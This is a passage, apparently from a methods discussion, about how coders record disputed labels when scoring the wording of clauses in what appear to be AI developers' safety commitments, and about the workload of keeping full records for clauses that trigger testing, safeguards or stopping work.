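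If coders keep disagreeing about a label, they can omit it but keep the doubtful case and the competing verdicts. Another reader can check these without knowing the difference between vagueness and generality, although a drafter would have to work out which kind of latitude the wording leaves before choosing a remedy.

Filling in the record also takes time. Stelling and colleagues wrote more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions for their 780 scores, and writing four entries for every clause could take even longer. A small team could keep full records only for clauses that determine whether a developer has to test a model, add safeguards or stop work, and give the other clauses an ordinary score.
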